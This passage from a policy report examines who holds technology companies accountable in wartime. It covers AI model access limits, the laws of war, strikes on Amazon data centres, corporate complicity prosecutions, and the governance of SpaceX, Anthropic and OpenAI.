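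Withholding Mythos makes it harder to copy directly, but Fable is available to the public, so Anthropic has tried to limit what competitors can learn from it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 does not answer prompts about distillation and gives worse answers to prompts about building the most advanced AI. Fable's filters also block most of the cybersecurity answers that a competitor would want in order to copy it.

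The Decoder reported that AISI believes models increasingly gain cyber ability as a by-product of general improvements in programming and independent work. A company that trained its model on Fable's programming answers might therefore still gain some of the cyber ability that Fable's filters were meant to block.

A lab that wants to stop distillation by cutting off access has to know who its customers are, and Anthropic's experience in June shows how difficult that is. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. These controls would let a lab obey the next order without switching off its model for everyone. They would work best on honest customers, such as an allied government that applies under its own name. But a company that wants to copy the model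 can open accounts through subsidiaries or intermediaries, as Chinese firms have already done to get around Anthropic's own bans.

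## To whom are the companies answerable?

A company may be prosecuted for helping an army commit a crime, but if it refuses to help an army, it usually answers only to its own board, because hardly any law obliges it to supply a war. This matters because several of the most disputed access decisions were decisions to withhold something, including the refusal of Starlink coverage near Crimea, Anthropic's two limits and Planet's missing images of Iran.

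### What the laws of war ask of a company

International humanitarian law protects technology companies more than it regulates them. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy, a law institute. The law binds individuals and the states and armed groups that are fighting, but it doesn't bind companies directly. An engineer who attacks a hospital's network as part of a war can therefore commit a war crime. States must also take reasonable steps to stop the companies and people under their authority from breaking the law.

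A company's employees are civilians, and an enemy may not attack them unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only for as long as they do so. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm a belligerent's military operations, or to kill people or destroy things that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of an operation that does. And it must be designed to support one side against the other.

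Under this test, people who write and sell malicious software keep their protection, just as workers in a munitions factory do. Employees who share warnings about cyberattacks to protect civilian systems also keep theirs, but they might lose it if they do so to protect a military target. By the same reasoning, a researcher who trains Claude in San Francisco is like the munitions worker, while an engineer who adjusts a model to help choose targets for that night's strike is probably taking a direct part. OpenAI's security-cleared staff working alongside the Pentagon have good reason to ask which of these their work resembles. Some employees couldn't answer, such as staff defending a power company's network who don't know whether the intruder is a criminal or an army.

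The test for buildings and equipment is different. They become lawful targets if they make an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling them would give the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. Overcash, in *Technology Companies as Tools of International Competition*, argues that Starlink's equipment meets this test because Ukraine fights with it. That seems right for a terminal used to steer an armed drone, but it is less clear for one satellite among thousands, because the network can route data around it. Greipl and colleagues think this kind of redundancy can make it hard for an attacker to show a definite advantage. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* disagrees, at least about data centres. It argues that destroying one of several that hold the same military data still gives a definite advantage, though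 a small one that may not justify much harm to civilians.

The law of neutrality places even fewer duties on companies. It governs relations between states at war and neutral states, and it was never meant to stop a neutral country's merchants from trading. Under the 1907 Hague Convention, a neutral state doesn't have to prevent private firms from selling weapons to either side. One of the convention's rules comes close to covering Starlink. If a neutral state restricts communications, it must restrict both sides equally and make private owners of cables and wireless equipment do the same. But that duty falls on the state, and the United States was hardly neutral while it was arming Ukraine.

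The ICRC can advise companies, but it can't fine them or order them to do anything. *From hackers to tech companies* (Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to learn the law, work out how their services could expose staff and customers to attack, and keep military and civilian systems apart as far as possible. Guidance for governments, based on consultations with over 100 states and other participants, was still forthcoming in July 2026, according to the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026).

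### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said a drone also damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Georgia Tech describes this as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime.

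Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that one can fail without taking the others down, but the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE at once, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). People in the UAE lost access to banking and food delivery apps. In September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones. By then its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), though most customers had moved elsewhere.

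On 31 March, Iran's state media went on to threaten a list of American technology companies that included Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Palantir and Nvidia. American or Israeli forces may also have hit a data centre in Tehran that month, according to reports mentioned in NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the centres supported American military and intelligence work. Iranian state television said the Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in that work, but an attacker must establish an object's role before firing at it and, if in doubt, treat it as civilian. Just Security found no public evidence that any army was using these buildings, and American rules generally require contractors to keep defence data inside the United States or on Pentagon premises. The Pentagon buys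 cloud services from Amazon, but a contract doesn't make all of the company's property a lawful target. The strikes were unlawful unless an army was using the centres or was almost certain to use them later.

If an army was using the data centres, the legality of Iran's attack depends on a dispute over buildings used by both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a military target, so an attacker doesn't have to count damage to civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must count that damage and look for ways to reduce it. Iran would therefore have a better defence under the American and Israeli view than under the Red Cross's.

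The attack did much more harm to Amazon's customers than to Amazon, whose cloud business took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter. A bank in Dubai usually can't tell whether its data is stored in the same building as an army's. Separating military from civilian servers would protect the bank, but Greipl and colleagues warn that this isn't always technically possible, that companies may resist the cost, and that some of the work has to happen before a war starts. They also leave open whether the law requires separation, but a government could require it in every defence cloud contract it signs.

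### When supplying an army becomes a crime

A supplier can be guilty of a war crime that someone else's soldiers commit. Prosecutors have to prove that the crime happened, that the supplier's help had a substantial effect on it, and that the supplier had the necessary state of mind, which courts define differently. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only that the helper knew they were assisting the crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, which is much harder to prove against a supplier whose motive was money. That court tries only individuals, so it could charge a chief executive but not a company.

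In the oldest well-known case, Bruno Tesch's firm sold Zyklon B, a pesticide with ordinary civilian uses, to the SS, which used it to murder people at Auschwitz. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Tesch and his deputy because it was satisfied that they knew how the SS was using the gas, and both were hanged. The court acquitted a technician at the firm who had no influence over the sales. Dutch courts later imprisoned Frans van Anraat for complicity in war crimes because he had sold Saddam Hussein's government a chemical for making mustard gas. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors hadn't proved he knew of any genocidal intent.

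Two recent cases against company executives show how long this can take. Swedish prosecutors accuse Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, formerly of Lundin Oil, of asking Sudan's government to have its army secure an exploration field. Africanews' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan* (2026) reports the prosecution's claim that this led to bombing, the killing of civilians and the burning of whole villages. The case depends largely on what the two men understood. According to ThePrint, prosecutors claim the men knew the army would have to seize the area by force, which both deny. The investigation lasted more than a decade, and the trial is the longest in Swedish history. The court has postponed its judgment to 17 February 2027, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026).

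The French cement maker Lafarge kept a factory running in northern Syria by paying nearly €5.6 million to intermediaries and armed groups, including Islamic State. In April 2026 a Paris court convicted it of financing terrorism and sentenced its former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. His lawyer said he would appeal. The former deputy director who led the negotiations with Islamic State received five years, according to JusticeInfo's *War and business*. The court fined the company €1.125 million, far less than the $778 million it had paid in the United States under a 2022 guilty plea.

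Lafarge was easier to prosecute than most technology companies would be, because paying Islamic State is a crime whatever the money buys, whereas selling cloud storage to a recognised government is normally legal. French investigators are still examining whether Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity, and a ruling on that would be a closer precedent for technology companies. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An unprecedented verdict* reports that the court refused compensation to the people who had worked at the factory because it held that individuals can't be victims of terrorism financing.

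Victims have lost their main way of suing American companies for complicity in abuses abroad. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, accused the American technology company Cisco of building surveillance systems that helped China find and torture them. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over some violations of international law. On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) that courts may not create new grounds for such lawsuits, because only Congress can. It also held that a separate law on torture doesn't allow claims against those who only assisted the torturer. When the justices agreed to hear the case, they declined to consider whether knowingly helping is enough for complicity, as the questions listed in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026) show. So the ruling didn't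 clear Cisco, and Congress could restore such lawsuits.

Criminal liability may already have changed one company's decision about access to its technology. The Institute for Human Rights and Business wrote that Microsoft had discovered a risk of prosecution in Europe over its Israeli subsidiary's work. Until The Guardian's story in August 2025, Microsoft could say it didn't know what Unit 8200 was storing. Once Microsoft's own records supported parts of the story, that defence would have been much weaker for anything it did afterwards.

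But a test based on knowledge also gives a company a reason not to find out how its products are used. If Anthropic had full records of how the Pentagon used Claude in Iran, its executives might face harder questions from a prosecutor. Some courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which reduces this incentive, but a company that can't see into a classified network may not be deliberately ignorant.

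### The UN principles and the special rapporteur

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, expect more from companies than criminal law does. A company should investigate how its business might harm people, try to prevent the harm and report what it did. It should investigate more carefully during a war. The principles apply when a company causes or contributes to abuse, and also when its products link it to abuse by a customer. If its products are the only link, the company should use whatever influence it has over the customer and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship.

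A cloud company's influence comes mostly from its power to suspend service. If Google and Amazon gave up that power in the Project Nimbus contract, as The Guardian reported, they lost much of the influence the principles would expect them to use. Nobody can sue them for this under the principles, which are not a treaty and have no court.

They do give UN experts a standard for judging companies. Francesca Albanese, the special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, applied them in a report to the Human Rights Council in mid-2025. She found that Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Amazon had given Israel almost government-wide access to their cloud and AI technology. She also found reasonable grounds to believe that Palantir had supplied predictive policing technology and software for battlefield decisions. She described this as part of an "economy of genocide", urged companies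 to stop business linked to abuses, and asked prosecutors to investigate executives.

Albanese had sent her allegations to more than 45 of the companies and institutions she named, and 15 replied. Google has long denied that Nimbus is aimed at weapons or intelligence work. Its co-founder Sergey Brin called the UN "transparently antisemitic" on these issues in a message to staff that The Washington Post obtained. Palantir has denied any part in the Israeli targeting programs known as Lavender and Gospel, but says it is proud to support Israel's defence. Microsoft had already said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

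A special rapporteur can't compel a company to produce its contracts, so Albanese relied heavily on public reporting and submissions from others. Her broadest conclusions also depend on whether Israel committed genocide, which Israel denies and the International Court of Justice has been asked to decide. The narrower claim that the companies supplied Israel's government with cloud and AI services is much easier to establish. In July 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Albanese, partly over her letters to American companies.

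### Who can overrule a chief executive

Somebody inside the company has the legal power to overrule its chief executive, but the structure differs a great deal between companies.

| Company | Who can replace the chief executive | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | The board | Elon Musk has controlled most of the votes that elect it |
| Google | Alphabet's board | Its two founders together hold just over half the votes |
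| Microsoft | The board, which shareholders elect with one vote per share | Large investors rarely oppose management |
| Anthropic | The board, a majority of which a trust can elect | The trust doesn't vote on contracts |
| OpenAI | The board, which a non-profit foundation appoints | The two boards share most of their members |

Musk is the extreme case. Around the time of the Crimea refusal, he held more than three-quarters of the votes in SpaceX, according to its filings with the US communications regulator, so he could replace directors who disagreed with him. In the Taipei Times in 2023, Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House called Musk's companies the main example of major technology platforms with "power without accountability".

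Giles doesn't think ordinary shareholders would necessarily choose better. He warns that in a war involving China, a company might choose its side based on the business it could lose by backing China's opponent. A board that answers faithfully to its investors might then abandon Taiwan, so accountability to shareholders only sometimes protects the people who depend on the company.

Anthropic tried to reduce this problem with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors and can elect a majority of the board. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, so the trustees have indirect power over him. But the trustees can't rewrite a contract, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without their consent. They would also struggle to act quickly. Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept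 the Pentagon's terms, which is hardly enough time to elect a new board.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's business has the same legal form. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so being affected by the company, for example by being listed in a surveillance database, doesn't give someone the right to sue under it.

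The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business, which gives it more direct control than Anthropic's trust has, but that control can be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, and he was back within five days because almost all the staff threatened to leave. If a board tried to dismiss a chief executive over a popular refusal of military work, or over an unpopular contract, the employees' reaction might matter more than the board's powers under the company's charter.

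Shareholders in public companies can also propose resolutions. In December 2025 investors asked Microsoft to report on how well it checks whether customers use its technology to violate human rights. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the largest shareholders, supported the proposal, but shareholders rejected it. Such votes are normally advisory, so Microsoft could have ignored the result even if the proposal had passed. At Alphabet the founders can block any resolution because they control a majority of the votes.

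### Legislatures and public opinion

A legislature, unlike shareholders, can make both the company and the government testify. It can summon executives, demand contracts, refuse to fund a programme or change the law. Members of the US Congress have mostly written letters, which are a weaker tool. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an investigation into Musk and Starlink in September 2023, as Overcash notes, after Walter Isaacson's biography included the claim about Crimea that he soon withdrew. In March 2024 House Democrats wrote to SpaceX about Russia's use of Starlink terminals. As the minority, they couldn't issue a subpoena on their own.

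The pattern continued in 2026, when Warren wrote a letter about the Pentagon's AI agreements and the nine senators asked unsuccessfully for an inquiry into the later Starlink disruptions. Some legislators evidently want to know who is making decisions, but their requests give Congress little power unless a committee's majority is prepared to insist.

Many of these decisions also affect people who can't vote for the legislators with power over the company. Ukraine's parliament can question its own defence minister about relying on Starlink, but it can't force an American executive to appear. The US Congress can, but people in Kherson don't elect its members.

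Surveys give a rough idea of whom Americans would trust to set limits. In a Pew Research Center report published in April 2025, 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The three-point gap is too small to support either side in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

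The questions were also about AI in general, not war, and people's answers could easily change with the case. A person may well say no when asked whether a company should be able to "veto" lawful military operations, then yes when asked whether it may refuse to help monitor Americans. A fairer survey would ask the same people about a refusal they are likely to approve of, such as refusing to help with domestic surveillance, and one they are likely to dislike, such as refusing to help Ukraine sink a warship. Anyone who supports a general right to refuse should accept both refusals.

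### Who could have reviewed the refusal near Crimea

The refusal of September 2022 is a useful test because Musk acknowledged the decision and explained it publicly.

| Body | Before or during the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's government | Could ask for coverage, and did | Could complain or look for another supplier |
| US government | Could have permitted the service under sanctions law, and perhaps tried to order it | Could put coverage under a government contract, and later did |
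| SpaceX's board | Could have set a policy on coverage in war zones | Could question Musk, who controlled its election |
| Red Cross | Could advise on the law, but not on whether to supply Ukraine | The same |
| Criminal courts | No role | No obvious crime to try |
| UN human rights experts | Could have asked SpaceX to assess the risks to people | Could criticise the decision |
| Congress | Had little chance to learn of the request in time | Could summon Musk and demand records |
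| The public | Didn't know | Could judge a disputed account a year later |

Only the first three could realistically have changed anything during the attack. Musk refused Ukraine's request. He cited US sanctions, but American officials reportedly told Ukraine that they couldn't pressure a private company. If both accounts are accurate, Musk and the US government each held the other responsible for the refusal. Nobody has shown that SpaceX's directors discussed the request, and they could not have outvoted Musk, the controlling shareholder, for long.

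The laws of war had almost no bearing on SpaceX's refusal. They did apply to the attack itself. Russian warships are lawful targets, and Ukraine would have had to limit the harm to civilians when striking them. But SpaceX had no duty under those laws to help, and withholding a service from an army that wants to sink a warship isn't complicity, even if the ship later fires missiles at a city. The families of people killed by those missiles would have to show that SpaceX owed them a duty, and it's hard to see what that duty would be.

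A contract could have provided for a review. Ukraine and SpaceX might have agreed on a map of where the service worked, a way to request changes, and a named official in Washington who had to answer within hours. The Ukrainian planners would then have known the limit before launching the boats, and someone answerable to voters would have had to take responsibility for any refusal, though coverage still wouldn't have been guaranteed. Because the terms of the Pentagon's later Starlink contract are secret, Ukrainians still can't check whether it includes any right to an explanation.
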